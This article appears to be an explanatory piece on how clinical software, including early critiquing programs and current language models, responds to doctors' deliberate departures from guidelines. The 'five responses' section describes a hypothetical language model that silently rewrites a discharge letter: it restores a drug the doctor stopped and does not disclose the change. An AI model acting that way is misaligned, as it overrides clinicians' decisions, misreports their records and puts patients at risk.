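# AI assistants and clinicians' deliberate deviations from clinical guidelines

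## Deliberate deviations and the ways software can respond

A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations for a medical condition, written by an expert body with the typical patient in mind. An order or plan that differs from the guideline is a deviation. Clinicians sometimes deviate on purpose because their patient differs from the one the guideline describes. Many clinicians now place orders through software, some of which checks the orders against guidelines and warns about mismatches. Newer tools use large language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and can read and write it, so they can also draft plans and notes. Software that resists every deviation gets in the way of good care for unusual patients, but software that accepts every deviation lets mistakes reach patients.

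### What guidelines cover

The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, gave a standard definition of guidelines in its report *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). They are recommendations meant to improve care, based on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Specialty societies write many guidelines, as do patient advocacy groups, health plans, companies and government-backed panels. The quality of the supporting evidence varies a lot. The Institute cited a study of American obstetric bulletins in which good and consistent scientific evidence supported only 29 percent of the recommendations. Careful panels therefore publish separate ratings for the quality of the evidence and the strength of each recommendation.

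Many guideline panels use a grading method called GRADE. As Guyatt (2025) explains in *Core GRADE 7*, a panel makes a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional recommendation when the balance is less clear. According to a table in the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, which deals with failing lung transplants, nearly all informed people would follow a strong recommendation, while most would follow a conditional one but a substantial number would not. A panel that makes a conditional recommendation therefore expects many deviations from it.

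The *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026), the current US guideline on cholesterol and other blood fats, uses a different scale. It sorts recommendations into classes: 1 is the strongest, 2a means "is reasonable", 2b means "may be reasonable", and 3 advises against. A separate code describes the evidence, and a recommendation's class does not always match the strength of its evidence. The advice that a decision to stop cholesterol drugs in an older adult should not rest on age alone is class 1, although only expert opinion supports it. The advice that stopping may be reasonable for a patient with less than a year to live is only 2b, although a randomized trial supports it. The wording of 2a and 2b differs only slightly, so a summary can easily lose the distinction. Anderson's summary of the guideline, *Top Take-Home Messages for Geriatric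 Clinicians*, heads the item on short life expectancy with "is reasonable", the wording of 2a. A program built from that heading would apply a stronger recommendation than the committee wrote.

Guideline writers acknowledge that their advice has limits. The preamble to the cholesterol guideline describes practices that suit patients in "most, but not all, circumstances". The *Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)-EAACI Guidelines* offer guidance for "typical patients", for clinicians to adapt. These limits have practical causes. The Institute of Medicine found that evidence on people with several illnesses at once is often missing, so many guidelines do not apply to a significant number of patients. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, add that guidelines leave out unusual cases because they have to be simple enough for people to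 read, and that committees update them slowly.

Deviation is also common. Large studies cited by Kaul and Khurshid found that only about 55 to 60 percent of care matches guidelines. Some of the rest is due to ignorance or outdated training. But they also cite a study in which physicians seemed to follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, which is hard to explain by ignorance. Off-label prescribing, the use of a drug outside its approved indication, dose or population, is a separate matter, because a guideline may well recommend it. It makes up 30 to 80 percent of drug use in some fields.

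### Deliberate and justified

A deviation is deliberate if the clinician chose it knowingly. It is justified if informed reviewers who knew the patient's circumstances would accept it as reasonable. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. In *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines*, Fürthauer, Flamm and Sönnichsen (2013) visited 58 general practices around Salzburg, Austria, and checked the treatment of 501 patients against nine guideline-based indicators. Where treatment fell short, they interviewed the doctor and patient separately. The examples below, adapted from situations in their study, illustrate the difference between deliberate and justified deviations.

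| | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate** | A doctor leaves out aspirin for a heart patient who already takes an anticoagulant, because the combination adds bleeding risk and no benefit. | A doctor stops a heart patient's statin because the cholesterol level has reached its target, although the guideline recommends continuing. |
| **Not deliberate** | A doctor forgets to prescribe metformin for diabetes, and the patient's kidneys turn out to be too weak for it anyway. | A doctor never starts a beta-blocker for heart failure, unaware that the guideline recommends one. |

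The aspirin case was common. Of 177 patients with cardiovascular disease, 53 took neither aspirin nor a similar drug. With a plain checklist, all 53 would have counted as failures. Only 12 did once the researchers accepted taking an anticoagulant as a good reason for the omission.

Across all the indicators, the researchers found 205 departures in 1,224 checks, and in 61.5 percent of the departures the doctor had wrongly judged the treatment unnecessary. That figure does not show how many of the errors were deliberate, because the researchers grouped doctors who answered "not indicated" with those who answered "I do not know". They acknowledge that some departures may have been conscious disagreement with the guideline. So even a face-to-face interview can fail to separate the two questions. Finding out how often expert reviewers accept a doctor's stated reason requires a different kind of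 study.

### Rules and language models

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. Much of it consists of rules. A typical rule, which could be based on one of the Salzburg indicators, shows a warning if the record lists cardiovascular disease and the medication list contains no statin. The warning is called an alert, and going ahead despite it is called overriding it. Some alerts are soft stops, which the clinician can dismiss on screen. A hard stop prevents the order unless someone else, such as a pharmacist, intervenes. Clinicians override a large share of the alerts they see, and after many irrelevant ones they pay less attention to the rest, which is called alert fatigue.

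A rule of this kind works on coded fields such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values. If the doctor writes in the notes that the patient is dying and wants fewer pills, the alert still appears. A language model can read that note and adjust, but it can also write, which creates a risk that a simple warning rule does not. If asked only to tidy up a discharge letter, a model may put the statin back on the medication list, because statins usually follow heart attacks in the texts it learned from.

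A circumstance that a model can read may still not affect its recommendation. Kaul and Khurshid tested OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions from guidelines and similar documents, on a published case. An 87-year-old woman had a weakening heart, swollen feet and an unsteady gait, and often failed to take her medicines. Her physician had determined that diltiazem was causing the swelling, and that the furosemide she took for the swelling was lowering her potassium. The physician replaced the diltiazem, cut the furosemide and added no other drugs. OpenEvidence recommended more furosemide and additional drugs. Its plan did nothing to reduce the number of pills, although the question had mentioned her trouble taking them.

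A model's response to an exception depends heavily on which text it has to treat as the authority. In another of their tests, Google's Gemini received a real case in which ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug used off-label, had resolved a woman's pancreatitis. With the official drug label as its reference, Gemini endorsed the answer that the drug would not work. With the published case report attached, it answered correctly, and it still rejected ivacaftor for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that a model can be capable of handling an exception and still fail to do so because of the sources its designers instructed it to rely on.

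### Five responses, two patients

A hypothetical 84-year-old patient had a heart attack fifteen years ago and has taken a statin ever since. In the past year she has lost weight, fallen twice and become breathless from lung disease. She takes eleven drugs and has told her doctor that she wants fewer. The doctor expects her to live less than a year and stops the statin.

With this order, her doctor deliberately departs from the general advice for heart attack survivors, for whom Blumenthal and colleagues set low cholesterol goals. The deviation is justified because it fits their exception for short life expectancy, which draws on a trial of 381 people with less than a year to live. In that trial, stopping statins did not significantly raise short-term mortality and slightly improved quality of life.

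A second 84-year-old has the same history of heart attack and takes the same statin, but she is fit and swims every morning. Her doctor stops the drug because her cholesterol is "at target", which is deliberate and mistaken. The two orders are identical in the fields that a simple rule checks. Software can respond to them in five ways.

The software can **say nothing**. This suits the frail woman, because her doctor loses no time and she gets the care she asked for. In the swimmer's case, it leaves an error uncaught, and nobody may look at the decision again until she has another heart attack. An observer also can't tell whether the software weighed the order and found it reasonable or never checked it.

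Software can **flag** the deviation with an alert that the patient has cardiovascular disease but is not on a statin. The swimmer's doctor may reconsider, unless alert fatigue has set in. The frail woman's doctor doesn't need the alert and dismisses it in a few seconds. The greater risk is that, if the alert returns at every visit, a colleague who has never met her may eventually follow it and restart the drug.

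**Asking for the reason.** The frail woman's doctor types that she has less than a year to live and wants fewer pills. This is recorded as an exception that later colleagues can read and that can switch off further alerts. The swimmer's doctor types "cholesterol at target", which reveals the mistake so that a pharmacist or a model could catch it. Asking is the only one of the five responses that brings in new information, and in principle it helps both women. But it takes time at every deviation, and a hurried doctor may type anything to dismiss the box.

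**Blocking.** A hard stop gives the swimmer the firmest protection, but until someone else releases the order, it also keeps the frail woman on a drug that she and her doctor have agreed to drop. The delay does little harm with a statin, but it could do a great deal with a drug that a patient needs within the hour or one that is causing a dangerous reaction.

**Silent rewriting.** A model drafting the discharge letter lists the statin as a current medicine without noting the change. The swimmer gets her drug back by luck, but her doctor doesn't learn of the mistake and will repeat it with the next patient. The pharmacy also dispenses the statin to the frail woman, although her doctor had decided against it, and the letter misstates that decision. A doctor can object to an alert or a block when it appears, but has to notice a rewrite before objecting to it.

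### The missing reason

To choose the right response, software has to tell the two women apart, but the facts that distinguish them are often missing from its data. Blumenthal and colleagues list the factors to consider in a decision to stop: the patient's priorities, how well she functions, her other illnesses, frailty, the number of drugs she takes and her life expectancy. A record usually includes her diagnoses and drugs, but her priorities and life expectancy may be in a line of free text or only in her doctor's memory. Asking the patient is not a reliable substitute. Fürthauer and colleagues found that patients in Salzburg did not know the reason for 64.4 percent of the departures. Doctors attributed 22 departures to side effects, while patients attributed only 11 to them.

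Researchers who study these decisions after the fact probably face the same gap. *Target trial emulation of statin discontinuation in multimorbid older adults with polypharmacy* compared older people with several illnesses who stopped statins with others who continued. Within a year, 27 percent of those who stopped had died or had a cardiovascular event, against 18 percent of those who continued. Most of the excess was deaths from causes other than heart disease, which stopping a statin would not obviously cause. The higher rate more likely reflects doctors stopping the drug in patients they could see were declining than harm from stopping it. Adjusting for falls and weight loss barely changed the result, so if that explanation is right, the doctors were responding to something those two measures did not capture.

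More complete records would help, but they would not settle every case. Suppose a fit woman of about 80 takes a statin but has never had heart disease. In STAREE, an Australian trial of starting atorvastatin in nearly 10,000 people aged 70 or over, the drug cut major cardiovascular events from 8.3 to 6.0 percent over about six years but did not significantly extend survival free of disability (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). The French SAGA/SITE trial tested stopping statins in people aged 75 or over who had no heart disease. After three years, 7.2 percent of those who stopped had died, against 7.9 percent of those who continued, according to the clinical reference service epocrates. Stopping did not improve quality of life, as Lin (2026) notes in *Discontinuing Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults*. Two careful reviewers could read these results and disagree about whether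 she should stop. The answer depends largely on how she weighs a daily pill against a modest chance of avoiding a heart attack or stroke, and the software will have that information only if someone has asked her and recorded her answer.

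## Early programs that critiqued the doctor's plan

Medical software ran into the problem of deliberate deviations long before language models. In many advisory programs of the 1970s, the doctor typed in the facts of a case and the program returned a diagnosis or a treatment without using the doctor's own plan. In the 1980s, several research groups built programs that took the doctor's plan first and then commented on it, an approach known as critiquing.

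### ONCOCIN and the small corrections

ONCOCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors who treated cancer patients under research protocols. These protocols specify the drugs, doses and dates, and how far to cut a dose if, for example, the patient's white blood cell count falls too low. Its designers intended busy clinicians to use the program themselves. ONCOCIN proposed a treatment based on the protocol, and a doctor who wanted something else had to change the proposal.

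Doctors disliked this, as Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe reported in *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans* (1983). Many of the disagreements were minor, but a doctor who had already settled on a treatment still had to overrule the computer to get it. Langlotz and Shortliffe therefore adapted ONCOCIN to start from the doctor's plan. With invented numbers, a critique goes like this:

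1. The doctor enters a plan. She orders a drug at 80 percent of the full dose because the patient's white cell count is low.
2. The program builds its own plan from the protocol and the same patient data, and arrives at 75 percent.
3. It compares the two plans.
4. It comments only on differences that matter. It lets 80 percent pass, but a full dose would bring up an explanation of why the protocol calls for a reduction.

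The fourth step is the hardest because someone has to decide in advance which differences matter. The size of a difference is also a poor guide to whether it is a mistake. Van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, pointed out that such systems use the protocol as a substitute for the doctor's intentions. That is reasonable in a cancer trial, where the doctor has agreed to follow the protocol, but the systems can only criticize the doctor for not following it. A doctor who halves a dose so that a patient is well enough to attend a daughter's wedding would get the same comment as one who misread the blood count. Critiquing programs avoided arguing with doctors over trivial differences, but they did not yet distinguish justified deviations from mistaken ones.

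### ATTENDING and fields without a protocol

Much of medicine has no protocol to compare a plan with. In *Critiquing Anesthetic Management* (1983), Perry Miller, an anesthesiologist at Yale, presented ATTENDING, a program that critiqued an anesthetist's plan. He objected to programs that in effect tried to tell physicians how to practice. In *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), he emphasized identifying a plan's risks and the tradeoffs between them.

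Anesthesia has many such tradeoffs. Suppose a patient with severe asthma needs an emergency operation soon after a meal. Placing the breathing tube quickly keeps stomach contents out of the lungs, but placing it before the anesthesia is deep enough can set off an asthma attack. Two competent anesthetists might choose differently, and a program that discusses risks can show each of them the dangers of their choice without labeling either choice wrong.

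Miller later built HT-Attending, which critiqued the treatment of high blood pressure, and a toolkit for making similar programs. American doctors could also dial in to HT-Advisor over the American Medical Association's network and submit a case along with the drugs they intended to prescribe. For all of these programs, the doctor had to describe the patient and the plan to a computer, on top of keeping the medical record.

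### HyperCritic

Some general practitioners in the Netherlands had already switched from paper to electronic records, and more than 200 sites used a system called ELIAS. Van der Lei and Mark Musen built HyperCritic, a program that read ELIAS records and commented on the treatment of high blood pressure without asking the doctor any questions.

HyperCritic was not given the doctor's plan, so it inferred the plan by comparing the prescriptions at one visit with those at earlier visits. It labeled the changes with categories such as starting a drug, raising a dose, or replacing one drug with another. For each change, it checked for missing preparations, such as a blood test before treatment; unsuitable choices, such as a drug ruled out by the patient's other illness; overdue monitoring; and developments that called for a response, such as a side effect.

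One of van der Lei's examples is a 47-year-old man who started captopril, a blood pressure drug, at 25 mg a day. Two months later his pressure was still 155/100 and he had a cough. His doctor tripled the dose, prescribed a cough suppressant and noted that family members had a similar cough. HyperCritic produced three comments: the next dose should have been 50 mg, not 75; the record contained no check of kidney function since treatment began; and the doctor should consider stopping captopril because it can cause a tickling cough.

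The cough comment illustrates why van der Lei chose the name HyperCritic. The doctor probably knew about this side effect and had mentioned the family to explain why she suspected a virus. HyperCritic could not read that note because it was free text. Coding the note would not have helped, because the program could not weigh one finding against another. The comment still had some basis, since coughing relatives make a virus more likely but do not rule out the drug as the cause.

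### HyperCritic against eight doctors

In *Comparison of computer-aided and human review of general practitioners' management of hypertension* (1991), Van der Lei, Musen and colleagues tested HyperCritic on the records of 20 randomly selected patients, covering 243 visits. Eight physicians reviewed the same records: two hospital internists, three general practitioners from university institutes and three ordinary general practitioners. Neither the physicians nor HyperCritic could consult the doctors who had treated the patients. In a second round, each physician judged whether each reviewer's comments were correct. They also judged the comments that only HyperCritic had made, without knowing that these came from a computer.

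The exercise produced 468 different comments, and at least six of the eight physicians accepted 260 of them. HyperCritic had made 118 of the 260. It missed the others mainly because of its limited scope. Of the 93 accepted comments on diagnosis that it did not make, 80 concerned matters its designers had left out. The comments it did make were fairly sound, and all but 10 of the 169 were accepted by at least four physicians. No physician had thought of 31 of HyperCritic's comments, and the panel accepted 20 of those.

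The researchers also gave every reviewer an "index of merit", which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Sensitivity is the share of comments the majority endorsed that the reviewer also endorsed, and specificity is the share of comments the majority rejected that the reviewer also rejected. A reviewer who guesses at random scores about 0, and one who always agrees with the majority scores 1.

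| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Index of merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCritic | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Best physician | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Lowest-scoring physician | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

HyperCritic scored higher than all eight physicians, but the comparison favored it. The researchers removed comments that were outside the program's scope or depended on free text, and they counted the program's own vote when determining the majority view. The physicians also agreed little with one another, and a program can look good against such a panel partly because its members share no common standard. Across all nine reviewers, agreement beyond chance was 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

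HyperCritic was also more lenient than most of the physicians. Its designers preferred this because the doctor had not asked for advice, and too many irrelevant comments could cause alert fatigue.

The approach later reached everyday practice. AsthmaCritic applied Dutch guidelines for asthma and chronic lung disease to general practitioners' electronic records, also without asking questions. *Computed critiquing integrated into daily clinical practice affects physicians' behavior* (2006) reports a randomized trial in 32 practices, which found that the program changed how doctors behaved. That change may not have been an improvement for patients whose doctors had good reasons to deviate.

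### What the reviewers could not see

The HyperCritic comparison has a deeper weakness. The program and the panel worked from the same records, so neither could take into account any reason the doctor had not recorded. A small earlier study by van der Lei and two colleagues shows how much this can matter. An internist with an interest in high blood pressure read the records of five patients and made 48 comments. Three general practitioners who did not know the patients rated the comments, as did the doctor who had treated the patients.

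The treating doctor found 25 comments relevant and 23 irrelevant or only partly relevant. The most common explanation, given for 10 of the 23, was that the internist had misunderstood what the doctor was trying to do. For example, the internist objected to blood tests that seemed superfluous. The patient had asked for them because a relative with high blood pressure had recently died of a rare disease and she feared she had it too. In another case, the internist thought the starting dose of a drug was too low, but the doctor had prescribed it for a different condition. The panel of general practitioners did not catch these misunderstandings.

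Five patients of a single doctor are too few to establish a rate, and a doctor defending his own decisions is not a neutral judge. But the study shows that reviewers can agree that a criticism is sound even when it rests on a false assumption. Van der Lei traced the problem to the record, which mostly describes what the doctor did rather than why.

### Asgaard and the intention behind a step

Software could also use the intentions of the people who wrote the guideline, which are easier to obtain. In *The Asgaard Project*, Shahar, Miksch and Johnson (1998) proposed storing these intentions alongside the guideline's instructions, and designed a formal language called Asbru for this purpose.

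An Asbru guideline contains the actions to take, the conditions for starting and stopping them, and the intentions they serve. An intention is a pattern over time that the doctor should achieve, maintain or avoid. It can concern the doctor's actions, such as monitoring blood sugar once a day, or the patient's state. One intention in an Asbru guideline for diabetes in pregnancy is to avoid any period of high blood sugar longer than seven days.

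This allows five comparisons, which an invented case illustrates. A 58-year-old woman takes one blood pressure drug, and her pressure is 152/94. Under the guideline, her doctor should add a second drug, a diuretic. The doctor learns that she takes ibuprofen every day for a sore knee. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so the doctor stops it, arranges physiotherapy and does not add the diuretic. Two months later her pressure is 134/84.

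| Comparison | In this case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline's action and doctor's action | Add a diuretic; stop ibuprofen | Differ |
| Guideline's intended plan and doctor's plan | Step up drug treatment; remove a cause | Differ |
| Guideline's goal and doctor's goal | Both below 140/90 within three months | Match |
| Guideline's goal and patient's state | Below 140/90; 134/84 | Match |
| Doctor's goal and patient's state | Below 140/90; 134/84 | Match |

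A rule that checks only the first line would raise an alert. A program of the Asgaard type would check a separate knowledge base of treatment effects and find that ibuprofen raises blood pressure. It could then infer that stopping the drug serves the guideline's goal, and accept the plan. If the doctor had done nothing, the program would find no action that lowers blood pressure, which would justify a comment.

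The acceptance is provisional because the last two comparisons need a new reading. If the woman's blood pressure had still been 150/95 after three months, the program could have brought up the diuretic again. This is an advantage over a simple override, which usually ends the discussion on the day of the order.

Shahar and colleagues had built software to carry out Asbru guidelines by 1998, but they were still working on the part that would recognize intentions and critique doctors. Their paper therefore describes a design for that part but has no measurements of how often it would accept the right deviations.

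The design also has trouble with many justified deviations because it handles a doctor who takes a different route to the guideline's goal more easily than one who has a different goal. Suppose an 88-year-old patient faints when she stands up, and her doctor decides to leave her blood pressure at 150. The action, the plan and the goal all depart from the guideline. Guideline authors could use Asbru to exclude patients like her from a plan, but only if they had thought of them in advance. Similarly, the doctor of the frail woman who stopped her statin was no longer trying to prevent a heart attack years away.

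### Why the programs stayed small

Each of these programs covered a narrow field, partly because encoding medical knowledge took so much labor. Van der Lei's thesis cites 20 to 50 person-years as the typical effort behind a commercial expert system of the time. It also cites an estimate that a system for British general practitioners would need at least a million medical facts. Much of the difficulty was that experts often could not explain how they reached their decisions. In one experiment, the rules that plant pathologists gave for diagnosing soybean diseases performed worse than rules that a computer derived from cases the same pathologists had diagnosed.

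These programs also took work to maintain. In an older rule language called CARE, a programmer had to write a single drug side effect into four separate rules to cover all its uses. HyperCritic stored the side effect once, where its general checks could use it. This made changes much easier, but someone still had to enter every fact.

Missing data also limited HyperCritic. ELIAS coded prescriptions and laboratory results but left most of the patient's history in free text and had no codes for non-drug treatments, so HyperCritic could not comment on a decision to try weight loss first. Its designers also stopped it from calling a test unnecessary merely because it could find no reason for one.

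Language models make the encoding problem much easier because they can work from a guideline in ordinary prose. They can also read the note about the coughing family, though they may not give such context its proper weight. However, they are harder to correct than HyperCritic. If researchers cleared a drug of a suspected side effect, HyperCritic's maintainers could delete that one entry and the program would remove the monitoring advice that depended on it. A language model that learned the old belief from thousands of texts has no such entry to delete, and the belief can still influence its advice even when it is given a corrected guideline.

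Even a program that reads records better can't resolve physicians' disagreements over what good treatment is, or find reasons that were never recorded. A language model given the internist's printouts would have found no mention of the relative who died. It would have to ask the doctor why those blood tests were ordered, and HyperCritic's designers had ruled out asking so as not to disturb the doctor's routine.

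## How often a doctor's reason for deviating holds up

Van der Lei's reviewers often had to guess why a doctor had deviated, because the record contained no reason. Later researchers gave doctors a place to enter one and asked other doctors to judge it. In the main study of this kind, reviewers accepted about 94 percent of the reasons. In Salzburg, where researchers started from missing treatments, most deviations looked like mistakes. The results differ largely because the studies counted different deviations.

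### The exceptions at Northwestern

In 2008, Stephen Persell and colleagues at Northwestern University added a reporting tool to an electronic health record. Software checked patients against 16 quality measures, which turn guideline recommendations into yes-or-no tests. When a patient's care failed a test, the doctor could enter an exception, a reason for not following the recommendation in that patient. A panel of peers then judged each medical exception appropriate, inappropriate or uncertain. The researchers sent feedback to doctors whose reasons looked wrong, and later checked whether care had changed.

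Doctors recorded 650 medical exceptions in seven months, according to Global Family Doctor's summary, *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010). Of these, 36 had no medical reason. Of the other 614, a panel accepted 93.6 percent, rejected 3.1 percent and was unsure about 3.3 percent. Counting the 36 as failures lowers the accepted share to 88 percent.

The results also varied by condition. The table adds counts from a news report on the study, Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*.

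| | Inappropriate | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 7 (6.9%) | 10 |
| Heart failure | 0 | 2 |
| Diabetes | 10 (10.8%) | 8 |
| Preventive services | 2 (0.6%) | 0 |

Preventive services made up 336 of the 614 exceptions, and the panel accepted all but two of those, probably because prevention has many clear-cut exceptions. For example, a woman who has had her cervix removed rarely needs cervical screening. The panel accepted 241 of the 278 exceptions for the three diseases, or 87 percent, and about 81 percent of those for diabetes alone. For software that deals with chronic disease, these lower rates are a better guide than the overall 94 percent.

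In 78 cases the doctor's reason was that the patient did not have the diagnosis that had triggered the alert. Such an entry corrects the record without disputing the guideline. Cardiovascular Business reports a disagreement rate of 10.2 percent, which is far too high for the whole set but matches 8 of these 78 cases. If the rate does refer to these cases, some of the wrong exceptions were errors about which disease the patient had. Persell and colleagues also found what they called myths and misconceptions about treatment.

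Feedback led doctors to change their management in 8 of the 19 cases the panel rejected and 2 of the 12 it was uncertain about. Each review took less than five minutes, but the panel needed 65 reviews for every change in care, which could mean five hours of work. The researchers suggested dropping review where doctors rarely gave wrong reasons. If the panel had skipped preventive services, it would have judged less than half as many medical exceptions and still found 17 of the 19 it rejected.

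Because doctors' reasons for deviating are rarely wrong, an automated reviewer can have fairly low error rates and still be wrong in most of its objections. Suppose a program caught 90 percent of the inappropriate exceptions and wrongly challenged 10 percent of the appropriate ones. Among Persell's 614 exceptions, it would catch 17 mistakes and raise about 57 needless challenges, so more than three-quarters of its objections would be wrong.

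### Failures that were not failures

Persell's team studied exceptions that doctors had entered themselves. Kmetik and colleagues (2011) instead used software to search the records of 47,075 patients with coronary artery disease at five practices. For each of four drug measures, the software looked for a prescription and, if there was none, for a recorded exception. Only 3.5 percent of the patients who were recommended a drug had an exception and no prescription.

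The researchers then read 538 randomly chosen records by hand and confirmed 92.6 percent of the exceptions that the software had reported. This is close to Persell's figure, but it measures how often a person who read the record also found an exception, usually a contraindication, an allergy or an earlier bad reaction. No panel had to agree that leaving out the drug was wise. Clinicians prescribed the drug to many other patients who had an exception. An old side effect may be a reason to avoid a drug, but a doctor can also decide to try it again.

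The apparent failures, in which the automatic report showed neither a drug nor an exception, were more troubling for software. The researchers read 592 of these records and found a prescription or an exception that the software had missed in 74.6 percent of them. An alert based on the same data would have been needless for about three in four of these patients. The practices were a convenience sample and the study covered only drugs, so the proportion may well differ elsewhere. Some of the remaining quarter may also have had good but unrecorded reasons for not being prescribed the drug.

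### Why the Salzburg doctors look worse

The Salzburg figure of 61.5 percent covered only misjudgments by general practitioners. Fürthauer and colleagues put the share at 72 percent when they included misjudgments by specialists and hospitals. By these figures, a program that challenged every deviation would usually be right.

However, the share depended heavily on the treatment. The researchers blamed the general practitioner's misjudgment for 78 percent of the 69 departures in treating high blood pressure. They blamed it for only 5 of the 15 cases in which patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, were not on an anticoagulant. Doctors said that four of the other patients had a contraindication and three were unwilling to take the drug.

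Some of the errors the researchers counted are also debatable. The guideline allowed combinations of up to four blood pressure drugs, and 19 of the 69 patients with uncontrolled pressure already took three. The researchers classed all but nine of the 69 departures as misjudgments by a general practitioner or specialist, so their count includes at least ten of the patients on three drugs. A doctor who hesitates to add a fourth drug for a 75-year-old has not necessarily misunderstood the guideline. The researchers also did not specifically collect data on most contraindications, so they relied on doctors to mention them.

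Even so, the gap with Chicago is mainly due to selection. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose doctors deviate from a guideline 100 times. In 60 cases they forgot the treatment or did not know about it, and in 40 they chose to leave it out. Reviewers would accept 36 of the 40 choices and, for simplicity, none of the 60 oversights. An auditor who looks at all 100 deviations would correctly find that 36 percent are justified, while a researcher who looks only at recorded exceptions, here the 40 choices, would correctly find that 90 percent are justified.

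An alert strengthens this effect because it reminds doctors who forgot the treatment, and some of them then order it. Those who still refuse are more likely to have a reason. The review *Healthcare providers' adherence to breast cancer guidelines in Europe* describes a setting where clinicians routinely used OncoDoc2, a program that applies breast cancer guidelines. The remaining deviations were deliberate and concentrated in a few groups, such as elderly patients before surgery, and mainly in areas where good evidence was lacking.

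A systematic review by Arts and colleagues (2016) covered only intentional deviations and sorted the reasons reported in earlier studies. Patient preferences and contraindications stood out. It is less clear how often the reasons were valid. The abstract of Arts's thesis, *Improving medical decision making* (2016), which includes the review, describes them as "frequently and sometimes valid". Konijnendijk, Boere-Boonekamp and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals' response*, cite the same review for the firmer claim that valid reasons often support deviations. The review is good evidence that legitimate reasons exist and of what they tend to be, but it gives no rate that a designer could build into software.

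Konijnendijk and colleagues also show how much measured adherence depends on which reasons are accepted. They studied whether Dutch doctors and nurses followed a guideline on suspected child abuse, and counted a skipped step as followed if there was a valid reason for skipping it. Counted this way, adherence was between 80 and 100 percent for six of the seven steps. One accepted reason for not asking outside professionals for information was that the child or the caregivers had not agreed. Another panel might have rejected that reason if a caregiver was the suspected abuser.

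Which figures apply depends on whether the doctor has given a reason. Before the doctor responds, a missing treatment could reflect something like the Salzburg mixture of gaps, slips and choices, or the faulty data that Kmetik's team found. Once the doctor has given a specific medical reason, the odds that the deviation is justified are closer to Persell's results. The 94 percent figure doesn't show that software should never raise the question, because Persell's doctors gave their reasons in response to alerts. Audits of overridden drug alerts, where the doctor may give no reason, involve yet another mixture.

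### When an exception is worth money

Unlike Persell's doctors, British general practitioners had a financial incentive to enter exceptions. In 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied about a quarter of their pay to quality indicators. Doctors could remove a patient from the calculation, a practice known as exception reporting. Roland (2016), in *Should doctors be able to exclude patients from pay-for-performance schemes?*, gives the example of a patient with diabetes who is dying of lung cancer, for whom strict cholesterol control would be inappropriate. Roland had advised on the negotiations that produced the scheme.

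Practices have a financial incentive to exclude patients who miss a target. Suppose a practice has 100 patients with high blood pressure, 63 of them reach the target, and full payment requires 70 percent. If the practice excludes 10 of the 37 who missed the target, its score rises to 63 out of 90, or exactly 70 percent, without any change in patients' blood pressure.

In *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2012) examined nearly all English practices (8,229) in 2008–9. The median practice excluded 4.5 percent of eligible cases. Exclusion rates were lowest for indicators that only required a measurement, at 2.4 percent, and highest for those that required a treatment, at 10 percent. For beta-blockers in coronary heart disease, the median was 24.4 percent.

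Most of these exclusions did not depend on a doctor's clinical judgment. For the indicators with usable data on reasons, about 41 percent of exclusions were logistical, mostly because the patient had only recently joined the practice or been diagnosed. Another 30 percent were patient refusals, and about 26 percent were clinical. The breakdown is weakest for prescribing, where deliberate deviations matter most, because it leaves out all the treatment indicators. For those, the national database could not separate refusals from contraindications.

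Several findings suggest that money influenced the numbers:

- Doran and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of a practice's exception rate for an indicator was having missed full payment on it the year before. Such practices had rates 2.3 percent higher on average.
- Roland describes a local scheme that paid more for higher targets in cardiovascular care. Practices reached the new targets largely by reporting more exceptions.
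- Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010), in *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, compared exception rates between and within practices and concluded that the differences suggested gaming.

Gaming seems to have been modest in scale, though. An earlier analysis of 8,105 practices by Doran and colleagues found that it was rare, according to *exception reporting improves pay performance benefits* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2008). In the 2012 study, exceptions of all kinds added £30.8 million to the cost of the scheme, or £3,834 for the average practice. Some of that money was for legitimate exceptions, so practices must have gained less than that from false ones. Missing a target can also prompt a practice to go back and record genuine exceptions that it had not bothered to enter.

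Later evidence is ambiguous in the same way. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* found that practices that left the scheme tended to have lower exception rates than those that stayed. Once no payment depended on exceptions, these practices may have stopped inventing them or stopped recording real ones. The available data did not show whether the exceptions were clinically justified.

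In *Associations between exemption and survival outcomes*, Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2016) followed 2.46 million patients at 644 practices to compare the survival of excluded patients with that of others. After adjustment for age, illnesses and other factors, patients with a clinical exception had a 37 percent higher risk of death in the following year than patients without an exception, and those who had refused care had a 20 percent higher risk. One explanation is that doctors excluded the right people, because frail and dying patients gain little from strict targets. Another is that some patients died sooner because they missed treatment that would have helped. As with the patients who stopped statins, adjusting for recorded diagnoses cannot show which explanation is correct.

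In the same study, an average of 48 percent of exempted patients with diabetes met the quality standard anyway, so an exemption did not necessarily mean that a patient went untreated. The figure ranged from 8 to 80 percent across indicators. Some practices may have used exemptions too freely, and some patients may have refused a test and later changed their minds.

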